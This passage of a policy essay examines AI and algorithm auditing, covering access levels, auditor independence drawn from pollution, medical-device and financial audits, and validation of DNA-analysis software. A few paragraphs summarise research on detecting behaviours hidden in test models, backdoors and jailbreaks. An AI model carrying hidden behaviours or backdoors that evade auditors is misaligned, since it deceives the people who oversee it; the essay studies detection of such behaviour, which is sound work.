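Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. Developers can produce quite different models from the same training data or with the same training procedure, so an auditor who has seen only the data and procedure can't say how the finished model behaves. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car.

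An auditor can still learn from documents where to look. Around 2017, Facebook's feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the formula might have pushed Facebook to justify the weighting. But the auditor would have needed the running system, or data from it, to measure the weighting's effect.

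Black-box access is enough to check many claims about a system. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that is supposed to maintain a certain accuracy when its images contain a specified amount of noise. The auditor can add the noise and count the errors. But querying a system cannot show whether its developer investigated a known fault before release.

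Researchers don't use the terms for levels of access consistently. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial access to a model's internals, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, system prompts and other records of a deployed system, but not the model's internals. A company could satisfy a requirement for "grey-box access" with either, so a standard should list the items the auditor gets.

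### Whether deeper access finds more problems

Casper and colleagues wrote when outside auditors of the most capable models mostly had black-box access. They argued that these auditors have to guess which inputs might cause trouble, while auditors with access to a model's internals can calculate which changes to an input make failure more likely. Further training on a few harmful examples can also restore abilities that a developer believed it had removed.

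*Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), a practising auditor's rebuttal published within weeks, argues that audits should establish whether a system treats people badly and that engineers should find out why. Auditors who also repair systems may have an incentive to find problems they can fix. On this view, auditors don't have to guess at inputs, because they can use all the historical data on how a system treated real people.

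That works best for a system already in use. Before release, nobody has seen how the new tool treats people. Old records can substitute, as they do for the county, but only if future applicants resemble past ones. For a new kind of product, there may be no suitable records. The argument about causes is stronger, because a county official deciding whether to switch on the tool needs to know that it wrongly rejects 6% of eligible Spanish speakers, and can leave the vendor to find out why.

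More recent experiments give Casper and colleagues only partial support. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent various auditing tools and measured how often it identified behaviours hidden in test models. The agent did best with black-box tools that helped it question the models more systematically. Tools that used the models' internals raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but made little difference on another. Access to internals therefore doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find more, at least with current tools. The experiments have little bearing on the value of a developer's documents.

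*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) supports deeper access and says that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers). But it cites Casper and colleagues for this claim, so it isn't independent evidence.

Deeper access makes a newer method possible. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained a limited set of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. This could reveal that the model already had the behaviour, even if they didn't know what triggered it. However, the auditor needs examples of the right kind of behaviour, and the researchers haven't established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm. Until they do, an auditor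 can use it to find leads but not to justify a pass or a fail.

Researchers can measure those error rates by planting flaws and checking whether an auditor finds them. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes such a test with 32 medical prediction models. The auditor, also an AI model, could only query the prediction models and run calculations. The researchers added the flaws out of its sight and had flawed and clean models answer in the same form. Because the auditor also examines clean models, a test like this can count false alarms as well as missed flaws. A standard could require such results before a new audit method is accepted.

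For a tool with a narrow task and good records, black-box tests on well-chosen data are probably enough to decide whether it passes. The case for deeper access is stronger for general-purpose models, whose users will include people looking for rare failures. Companies object that auditors might leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or run their analyses remotely without being able to copy the model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders still have very little such access, and developers decide who gets it.

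Even the developer doesn't see everything a system does. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never came up in controlled tests.

### Testing the right thing

An auditor can run many representative tests with full access and still measure the wrong thing. One example is the US health-care algorithm that Ragnedda and Ruiu discuss. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for a programme of extra care if their risk scores were in the top 3%.

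The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

At the cutoff for automatic selection, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients had about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because of barriers to getting care. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would therefore understate Black patients' needs.

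The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5% in a simulation that kept the algorithm's original target. Ragnedda and Ruiu wrongly attribute the rise to a closer measure of need. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. When they trained new algorithms on different targets, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with cost as the target and 26.7% with the number of chronic conditions. Changing the target therefore nearly doubled the share but left it well short of 46.5%. In a later trial with the manufacturer's national data, a target that combined health and cost removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same scores.

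This case supports both sides of the argument about access. The researchers found the disparity by comparing scores with health records, without examining the model's internals. They could explain it and test a remedy because they knew what the developer had trained the algorithm to predict. They write that without the training data, the target and the method, "we can only guess" at the mechanisms behind such disparities.

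An auditor could have made the same comparison before release, but someone would have had to ask for it. The auditor would have run the algorithm on one past year's insurance claims and checked the scores against patients' health the following year. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to name each proxy, such as cost, and explain why it represents the underlying goal. A standard could go further and require the auditor to test the system against at least one other measure of that goal. The second measure may also have flaws. Counts of chronic conditions, for instance, miss undiagnosed illnesses.

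### Keeping the result tied to the system

The system that an auditor tests may differ from the system that people later use. A standard can reduce this risk by requiring the audit report to identify the exact version tested, including the model, its settings, any cutoff scores and the instructions given to staff. If the buyer holds the software, the auditor can record a digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the files and changes when they do. If the software runs on the vendor's computers, the buyer can periodically resubmit a fixed set of inputs and check that the outputs still match. Ragnedda and Ruiu want public bodies' contracts to guarantee access to change logs and independent testing. Verma and colleagues report that many developers treat documentation as optional and time-consuming, so such logs may not exist unless someone demands them.

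The auditor should also choose the test cases and keep them from the vendor until the test. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The vendor should still know the published limit in advance, but not which applications the auditor will use.

The last requirement is a new audit after defined changes. Some of the laws that Cen and Alur listed in 2024 set a schedule, such as New York City's yearly audit, while others are triggered by a change, such as a "substantial" modification under the EU's AI Act. A vendor can replace a model the month after a yearly audit, and "substantial", like "sufficient", is hard to check until someone defines it. A standard could instead list the changes that require a new audit, such as a retrained model, a new source of data, a new group of applicants or a different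 cutoff, which may take only one line of code but affect thousands of people.

Full audits after every change would be impractical for systems that change often. Black-box testing, which Cen and Alur argue for, is more practical because an auditor can reuse the same procedure on a new model as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. The auditor could repeat those tests after every listed change and review the developer's documents only after larger ones. Each round needs new cases, since reusing old ones makes the statistics less reliable and gives the vendor time to tune the tool to them. The county would therefore need at least 149 new confirmed applications in each language for each round. If it receives too few in Spanish, caseworkers will have to handle the Spanish applications.

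## What audits in pollution control, medical devices and finance show about independence

An auditor with full access and plenty of test cases can still report a false result, and has a motive to do so if the audited organisation chose and pays them. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from outside computing.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. Under the scheme's formal safeguards, a firm can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and can lose its certification for filing false reports.

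*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

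The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly picked about half for a new arrangement.

| | Ordinary audits | Experimental audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose. | The researchers assigned an auditor at random. |
| Payment | The factory paid about 24,000 rupees on average. | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. |
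| Re-checks | Auditors expected none. | Staff of independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced. |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the re-checks. |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the ordinary audits without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for fine particles in chimney gases, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Suspiciously, about 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings in ordinary audits falsely showed compliance.

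The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as 39% of the particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest firms signing up.

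About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the experimental group (the unit puts different pollutants on a common scale). The fall came mainly from water pollutants and from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

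The pollution result is less secure than the result on false reports. It depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. They also warn that two years may be too short to tell whether the people doing the re-checks would eventually collude with the auditors.

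### Choosing, paying and re-checking

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the experimental group got randomly assigned auditors, central payment, a higher fee and re-checks all at once. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, and the pollution levels auditors reported jumped just as it began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

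Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on one another. Auditors who get a higher fee but no re-checks can keep the money and go on inventing readings. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with re-checks. And an auditor assigned at random will still skimp on measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost. The Gujarat results therefore don't show that central payment works by itself.

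A reform in Italy provides more evidence on the effects of letting officials choose their own auditors. Italian mayors used to pick the professional auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets. From 2012, as each auditor's term ended, a random draw selected the replacement. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with towns that switched later. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to under 1%. Towns with a randomly drawn auditor spent 9% more on repaying debt and increased their net surplus by 8%, largely because they collected more property tax. The effects were larger in towns where the old auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor.

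These results come from a national reform, not a trial, and the reform changed how auditors were selected without adding re-checks or bonuses. Selection was not the only change, because the draw also ended reappointment and brought thousands of new auditors into the pool. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not whether the auditors' reports were true. In 2019 the large municipalities won back the power to appoint the head of their audit committee, which suggests that they valued it.

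### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had a valid European certificate while it was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. European law let manufacturers choose the notified body that certified them, and PIP had chosen the German company TÜV Rheinland, which issued the certificate.

TÜV's main task was to audit PIP's quality system, meaning the written policies and procedures for designing, making and inspecting the implants. European law also required notified bodies to examine a file on the product's design and to inspect the manufacturer periodically. According to the *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. French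 authorities discovered the silicone in 2010.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, brought the case, arguing that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to read business records, examine devices or make unannounced visits, which the law made optional. But once there was evidence that a device might not comply, a notified body had to take all necessary steps. The court left national law to determine when patients could claim damages.

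The weakness of this rule is that inspectors have to investigate only once they have evidence, and an inspector who announces every visit and never checks the company's records is unlikely to find any. A French appeals court took a stricter view in February 2021. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges thought TÜV should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made. TÜV could have checked this with little more than purchase records and a production count.

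Courts disagreed for years about who should pay. A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, while German courts did not (National Law Review, *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*). An appeals court cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's top court overturned that decision in 2018 and called vigilance "an obligation" (Medical Xpress, 2018). TÜV Rheinland reports in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* that in May 2023 the top court quashed some or all of three appeals courts' 2021 rulings. In 2024 the same court held that a certifier could be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the circumstances, that could have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). TÜV's lawyer has objected that the company is being blamed for PIP's wrongdoing.

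The scandal helped lead to tougher European rules on medical devices, according to the Jersey Evening Post. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a notified body must audit such a manufacturer without notice at least once every five years and test a sample of its products. The rule makes a previously optional check mandatory, and an outsider can confirm that it took place.

The PIP case is a clearer warning about auditing a manufacturer's procedures instead of its product, as TÜV did, than about auditors who depend on their clients. It is often cited for the second reason, but it doesn't show that TÜV went easy on PIP to keep its business. A notified body with no commercial interest could have followed the same rules and missed the same gel. The EU's conformity assessment for some AI systems also relies on reviews of procedures and documents, so it could miss faults in the systems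 themselves.

### Financial auditing after Enron

Financial auditing in the United States has the most developed controls on auditors, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Many of the controls date from the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Enron had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning consulting fees from the company. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of what AI auditing can learn from other industries, reports that Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client is widely thought to have contributed to the scandal.

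Until 2002, a professional association of accountants set the standards for audits of public companies. That year Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created an outside body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to set them instead. The board also decides which firms may perform these audits, inspects the firms' work and can fine them. The act limits the other services a firm can sell to a company it audits, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to rotate. If the board finds certain weaknesses in a firm's work, it keeps them confidential as long as the firm fixes them within 12 months.

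Inspecting auditors seems to improve audits. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite one study in which auditors subject to the board's inspections did better work than those the board was not allowed to inspect, most of whom audited foreign companies. In another study, inspections drove weaker auditors out of the market. The evidence on rotating auditors is more mixed, because a new auditor brings a fresh view but lacks the previous auditor's knowledge of the company.

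None of this removes auditors' fear of losing the audit itself. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. The limits on other services also leave some temptation, since financial auditors do lower-quality work when a client seems willing to buy such services from them later, according to one of the studies in *Outsider Oversight*. In car emissions testing, garages with more to sell also pass more cars that should fail, and owners avoid garages that have failed their cars.

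Defenders of the arrangement can reply that an audit firm's reputation is worth more than any single client. Duflo and colleagues accept that concern for reputation gives auditors better incentives in a market with a few large firms. But they say recent American history, including the failures of credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, suggests it isn't enough without oversight.

### Who should choose and pay an AI auditor

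Farley and Lansang use financial auditing as their model and would rely on hired auditors who can be held legally liable. They concede that a hired auditor may publish narrow, favourable findings to win the next contract. As long as audits are voluntary, a company can also avoid bad news by not hiring an auditor. Farley and Lansang quote Cathy O'Neil, founder of the consultancy ORCAA, on lawyers who worry that an audit will uncover a problem their client can't fix and so destroy its "plausible deniability". O'Neil called this the most common reason she isn't hired for an audit.

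Raji, Xu and colleagues would have a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or pay auditors from a central fund. They compared audit systems in finance, health, transport and other fields, mostly in the United States. All of them gave auditors some way to see confidential information, and every system that let the auditee choose and pay the auditor also required accreditation. They consider auditors' lack of such access the most serious weakness in AI auditing.

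One proposal is for an oversight board that would set rules for auditors and discipline those who broke them. Auditors would need accreditation from a professional body but not a government licence, because studies disagree about whether licensing improves quality, and licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work. Academics, journalists, law firms and public-interest groups could all apply. To protect trade secrets, companies could let vetted auditors query a system through a controlled interface, an approach the US standards agency NIST uses to test face recognition.

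Accredited auditors would also get some legal protection. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University who were studying how it delivers advertisements, and Instagram threatened legal action against the German group AlgorithmWatch. An auditor who sold a company's secrets to a competitor could still lose accreditation.

Raji, Xu and colleagues want a register with at least a summary of every audit, so that companies can't hide unfavorable results. They also want audits repeated after an algorithm is released, because repeated audits showed that Facebook was still discriminating in the delivery of job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

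These proposals are sensible, but nobody has tested them together. The supporting studies come from many industries, and each usually examines only one feature. Raji, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that features may work only in combination, and that access, for instance, may matter only if the auditor is independent. The experiment in Gujarat gives some support to this view.

Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all measuring the same pollutants in a standard way. In Italy, the reform had greater benefits when auditors had more expertise, which Vannutelli interprets as a possible trade-off between avoiding bias and keeping knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where a client's books take a long time to learn. A pool of auditors seems realistic for hiring tools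 and benefits software, which many people know how to test. Finding enough qualified people would be much harder for the most advanced AI models, whose developers currently negotiate pay and access with a few outside groups.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because the limit for particles is a number, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and particles can be measured again. Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney in the same way should get similar readings. If an auditor's readings are repeatedly far below those from the re-checks, the auditor is probably cheating.

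Some tests of algorithms are just as well defined. The hypothetical county could choose its auditor at random, pay the auditor from a fee charged to all vendors, and have a second auditor repeat one audit in five. Suppose the first auditor reports that the tool wrongly rejected 5 of 500 eligible Spanish applicants. The second auditor runs the same version on the same 500 applications and finds 30 wrongful rejections. Unless the software's decisions vary at random, one of the auditors has made a mistake or lied. This is a stricter check than the one in Gujarat, where a factory's emissions could change between two visits.

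For most algorithmic harms, however, there is no agreed measure, so an auditor who wants to please a client can choose a favorable one instead of inventing readings. An auditor could have passed the US health algorithm without falsifying anything by checking it only against costs, and a second auditor with the same instructions would have confirmed the result. If the second auditor had been free to choose another measure and had found a large gap, a regulator could not have told from the two reports which auditor was biased.

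Other fields have this problem too. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made them more consistent, but they already had a code to apply. Among companies that followed the same US guidance on reporting climate risks, some disclosed nothing, while others published detailed emissions figures. Even preparing company accounts takes more judgement than measuring pollution, although accountants have had decades to agree on rules.

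Independence helps even when there is no agreed measure, because an auditor who doesn't need the client's approval has less reason to choose the measure that makes the client look best. The county could therefore assign and pay auditors in the same way to assess whether a tool treats applicants with dignity. But until someone defines undignified treatment, the county would have no correct answer to use when re-checking the auditors' work or calculating a bonus for accuracy.

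## DNA-analysis software: audits that met the standard but missed its goals

Jin and colleagues examined five American audits of DNA-analysis software and found that all five could pass as compliant with the national standard while falling short of the standard's own goals. Audits against a written standard should work for this software if they work anywhere, because forensic laboratories can test it against known answers. They can mix DNA from known people, run the mixture through the software and see whether it points to the right ones.

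### From a DNA mixture to a likelihood ratio

A swab from a gun or a door handle often holds DNA from several people. Analysts examine the DNA at markers, which are places in the genome where people tend to differ. Everyone inherits one variant of each marker from each parent, and sometimes the two are the same. Laboratory instruments show each variant as a peak, which is usually taller when there is more DNA. In a mixture, different people's peaks overlap. Some variants are present in amounts too small to register, and some peaks are artefacts of the laboratory process.

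Probabilistic genotyping software estimates which combinations of people's variants could have produced the peaks. An American court first heard evidence from such a program in 2009. The creators of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories were using it and that it had featured in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

The software's output is a likelihood ratio (LR), which compares two explanations of the same DNA results:

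LR = P(results, if the suspect contributed) / P(results, if the suspect did not)

A ratio of 1,000 means the results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if the suspect did not. The ratio isn't the probability that the suspect contributed, which also depends on the other evidence. A ratio below 1 supports excluding the suspect.

Suppose that one person's variants in a two-person mixture are clear, and that two genotypes (pairs of variants) could explain the remaining peaks at one marker. The software gives genotype A a weight of 0.9 and genotype B a weight of 0.1, according to how well each explains the peaks. In the population, 4% of people have A and 10% have B, so the average weight for a random person is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.046. The software divides the suspect's weight by this average. A suspect with A gets a ratio of 0.9 / 0.046, or about 20, a suspect with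 B gets about 2, and a suspect with neither gets zero. The software then multiplies the ratios from all the markers, so the result can reach the trillions, and a zero at a single marker can exclude someone.

The analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed DNA to the sample, which nobody knows for certain in a real case. *Interpretation of PowerPlex® Fusion data run on 3500xL* (2026), a protocol of New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner (NYC OCME), tells analysts to start with the marker that shows the most variants, divide the number of variants by two and round up. Seven variants, for example, imply at least four people. Analysts then adjust the estimate for peak heights and other signs.

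The estimated number of contributors is often too low for mixtures of many people's DNA, because people share variants and someone who left very little DNA may add no visible peaks. If five people contributed and the analyst enters four, the software has to fit the peaks to four people and may give no weight to the true genotype of whoever left the least DNA.

### Why laboratories have to test it themselves

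The developer tests the software first. Each laboratory must then run its own tests, called internal validation, before using the software in criminal cases, because the results also depend on the laboratory's equipment, settings and analysts. A main purpose is to find the range of samples on which the software works acceptably, which might be defined by the number of contributors, the total amount of DNA and how unequal the contributors' shares are.

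Jin and colleagues treat internal validation as an audit. The laboratory that performs it is the developer's customer, so it has some distance from the product. But it also plans to use the product, and its own analysts are part of what it should be testing.

In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences reported serious shortcomings in forensic science and called for standards. In 2015 the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) set up the AAFS Standards Board (ASB) to write them. The board's standard for DNA software is the *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), known as ASB 018. It has about two pages of requirements and an annex. It uses "shall" for mandatory provisions that an auditor can check and "should" for recommendations.

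The board wrote that validation gives a laboratory's customers what they need "to have confidence in the evidence provided". It defined validation as experiments that establish a method's reliability and limitations, with records showing that the method will consistently meet its "predetermined specifications". The laboratory's own DNA technical leader reviews and approves the documents that show conformity.

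### Five reports and a permissive reading

Jin and colleagues got the audits they studied from a voluntary public repository run by an association of crime laboratory directors. The repository held five reports on probabilistic genotyping software, all of them about STRmix, totaling more than 280 pages.

| Laboratory | STRmix version and year | Number of contributors used in the main error tests | Mixtures made specifically to include relatives |
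|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 2.4, 2016 | Analysts' estimate | No |
| Colorado | 2.5, 2018 | Analysts' estimate | Yes |
| Palm Beach County, Florida | 2.6.2, 2019 | True number | No |
| New York City | 2.7, 2021 | Analysts' estimate | No |
| Maryland State Police | 2.9.1, 2024 | True number | Yes |

Angela Jin, the first author, identified every "shall" requirement about internal validation and turned most of them into yes-or-no questions. Jin then searched each report for a passage that would justify a yes. Where a requirement's wording was ambiguous, the researchers chose the most permissive meaning. For example, ASB 018 requires "sufficient studies" to capture variability, so they asked whether the laboratory had tested at least two samples that captured at least one source of variability.

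They judged two of the requirements impossible to fail. One prohibits a laboratory's tests from going beyond the conditions covered by the developer's tests, and the other requires more tests of that kind for samples outside those conditions. But the board defined the developer's tests so broadly that the laboratory's own tests could count as part of them.

All five reports met the standard. Jin and colleagues then coded the text of the standard and an accompanying factsheet to identify the standard's goals, and compared those goals with what the laboratories had done at each of five stages, from scope to communication. The factsheet is an imperfect guide to the goals, because AAFS warns in its *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018* that its factsheets are not meant to interpret any part of a standard. Jin and colleagues rely on it most for the idea that "limitations" means limits on which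 samples a laboratory may analyse. Their reading is sensible, since a limitation that changes nothing in casework would be of little use, but a laboratory could dispute it.

### Leaving out the analyst

The likelihood ratio that reaches court depends on both the software and the analyst, so Jin and colleagues argue that the audit should cover both. ASB 018 defines a probabilistic genotyping system as software, or software and hardware. One clause directs laboratories to "address" accuracy, sensitivity (how well the software includes true contributors), specificity (how well it excludes everyone else) and precision. Two other clauses direct them to evaluate the analyst's inputs and to "consider" the effect of getting the number of contributors wrong.

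A laboratory can satisfy each clause separately, by measuring error rates with the true number of contributors and then changing the number in a few samples to see whether the ratios go up or down. It doesn't have to measure how often the software is wrong when an analyst has to estimate the number. Palm Beach and Maryland measured sensitivity and specificity with the true number, which they knew because they had made the mixtures.

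NYC OCME's 2021 report, *Internal Validation of STRmix™ v2.7 for Fusion 5C/3500xL Data*, shows how much this can matter. Five trained analysts agreed on an estimate for each mixture. The table compares the outcomes when their estimate was too low with those when it was right. "Wrongly excluded" means a true contributor got a ratio below 1.

| True number of contributors | Mixtures underestimated | Wrongly excluded when the estimate was too low | Wrongly excluded when the estimate was right |
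|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 of 169 | 16 of 30 (53%) | 22 of 254 (9%) |
| 3 | 9 of 90 | 12 of 27 (44%) | 11 of 225 (5%) |
| 4 | 37 of 80 | 54 of 144 (38%) | 6 of 172 (3%) |
| 5 | 25 of 40 | 54 of 125 (43%) | 0 of 25 |

The low estimates didn't cause all of these errors, because a contributor who left very little DNA is both easy to overlook when counting and hard for the software to detect. But when the laboratory reran correctly counted mixtures with the number of contributors set one or two too low, the software missed some true contributors, mostly those who had left the least DNA. The zero in the last row is weak evidence because its 25 comparisons come from only five mixtures. The analysts had counted 15 correctly, but some five-person mixtures didn't finish running.

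An auditor who always enters the true number of contributors will miss the errors that come from miscounting them. Wrongly excluding a contributor can clear a guilty person. It can also hurt an innocent defendant if the DNA would have shown that someone else handled the weapon.

The New York laboratory also relied on its analysts to catch errors without testing whether they would. When it overloaded 34 single-person samples with DNA, the software gave the true contributor a ratio of zero in five of them. The laboratory wrote that such results "are recognizable by trained analysts", who should dilute the sample and run it again. That may well be true, but nobody showed analysts these results to check.

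In some cases it isn't clear whose analysts took part. In a memo that opens Colorado's report, the laboratory's quality director wrote that ESR, the New Zealand institute that helped develop STRmix, had submitted the summary and data files. ESR's copyright notice appears on that report and on New York's 2016 report, which suggests that ESR did some or all of the work. The board wrote that "the laboratory shall validate" the system but didn't say which tasks the laboratory must do itself, so reviewing the developer's tests might meet the requirement.

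### No pass mark

ASB 018's definition of validation mentions "predetermined specifications", but no "shall" in the standard requires a laboratory to write any down. Jin and colleagues found that the reports often didn't define acceptable performance. In Maryland, up to 1.3% of comparisons with non-contributors gave false positives, and up to 16% of comparisons with true contributors gave false negatives. The laboratory wrote that the software had performed "as expected", but didn't say what rate would have been unexpected or whether a defence lawyer or a prosecutor would find 16% acceptable.

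Other reports described ratios as "high", "close" or "intuitive". New York's 2016 report defined specificity as the ability to "reliably exclude" non-contributors and later described some false positives as expected.

New York's laboratory tested the precision of STRmix without a pass mark. STRmix uses random sampling, so repeated runs on the same data give somewhat different ratios. In 2016 the laboratory reported that its results "remain close", within a factor of ten except for a four-person mixture. In 2021 the laboratory (NYC OCME) reported differences of 10-fold to 10,000-fold and accepted those too. It had a decent reason, because none of the differences moved a result from one reporting category to another. That would be a good criterion, but the laboratory mentioned it only when it discussed the results.

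### Which samples, and how many

Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures for sensitivity and specificity, and New York tested 40 in 2021. Even if the software had made no mistakes, 17 tests couldn't have ruled out a failure rate of 16%, and 40 couldn't have ruled out 7%. For precision, Maryland used one four-person sample and New York used eight samples with two to five contributors. Palm Beach didn't measure the new version's precision, citing its tests of an earlier version and its other experiments.

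None of the laboratories discussed whether it had tested enough samples. The AAFS Standards Board stated in the annex that it was not setting minimum numbers, and that the details would vary between laboratories. This is reasonable, because a laboratory that never analyses five-person mixtures shouldn't have to test them. But the board didn't ask laboratories to set and justify their own numbers.

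The laboratories often tested difficult samples in ways that revealed little about errors. Sunlight and age break down DNA, and degraded mixtures are common in casework. In 2016 New York artificially degraded one single-person sample and checked only whether the software still matched it to the right person. For its 2021 degradation experiment, it edited the data files of two single-person samples. Neither experiment measured how often the software would wrongly include someone in a degraded mixture. All five laboratories also tested accuracy only on single-person samples, although the standard lists simple two-person mixtures as suitable too.

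Omitting relatives is more serious. Relatives share many variants, so the software is more likely to wrongly include someone whose brother or sister left the DNA. New York and Palm Beach wrote only that the contributors to their mixtures shared variants to varying degrees, which is true of almost any set of mixtures.

The wording of ASB 018 allows an audit to meet the standard but miss its goals. It requires "these studies" to include samples that represent casework, but a laboratory can take "studies" to mean the audit as a whole, so any single experiment may use only easy samples. The requirement lists the number of contributors, their proportions and the total DNA as features the samples must represent. Degradation and shared variants appear with other features in the definition of a realistic sample, so it's unclear how far a laboratory has to cover them. The laboratory also doesn't have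 to write down which samples it intends to analyse.

### Errors that changed little

In New York's 2021 audit, the laboratory compared about 10,000 simulated strangers with several hundred mixtures, for a total of 3.69 million comparisons. About 0.65% gave a ratio above 1, and only one gave a ratio above 1,000. These comparisons are strong evidence that the software rarely gives a high ratio to an unrelated person, but they provide little evidence about relatives.

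In the one case with a ratio above 1,000, NYC OCME wrote that the stranger happened to share variants with the true contributors and that this "was not a failure of STRmix". Jin and colleagues cite the phrase as an example of the audits recasting errors as correct behaviour. The laboratory may be right that the software calculated the ratio properly and the shared variants were a coincidence, but a jury still needs to know how often the wrong person gets a high ratio, whatever the cause.

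In response to the result, the laboratory decided to treat any ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as uninformative, meaning it supports neither side. Jin and colleagues accept that this is a boundary, but it applies to the output and doesn't restrict which samples analysts may run. A false match with a ratio above 1,000 would still count as evidence against the suspect, and such matches are more likely when people share many genetic variants.

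None of the five laboratories used its errors to set limits for particular types of sample. After several false negatives, Colorado advised analysts to "exhibit caution". New York concluded in 2021 that the software was "suitable for use on casework samples in this laboratory", without saying which ones. ASB 018 refers repeatedly to "limitations" but doesn't define them or require a laboratory to list those it finds.

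A laboratory can still set limits elsewhere. Under its 2026 protocol, NYC OCME does not compare suspects with mixtures that analysts judge to have five or more contributors. Jin and colleagues found this kind of limit missing from the audit reports, but they left a relevant clause of ASB 018 off their list of requirements. Under that clause, interpretation protocols "shall be derived from internal validation studies", although it doesn't require a poor result to lead to a restriction.

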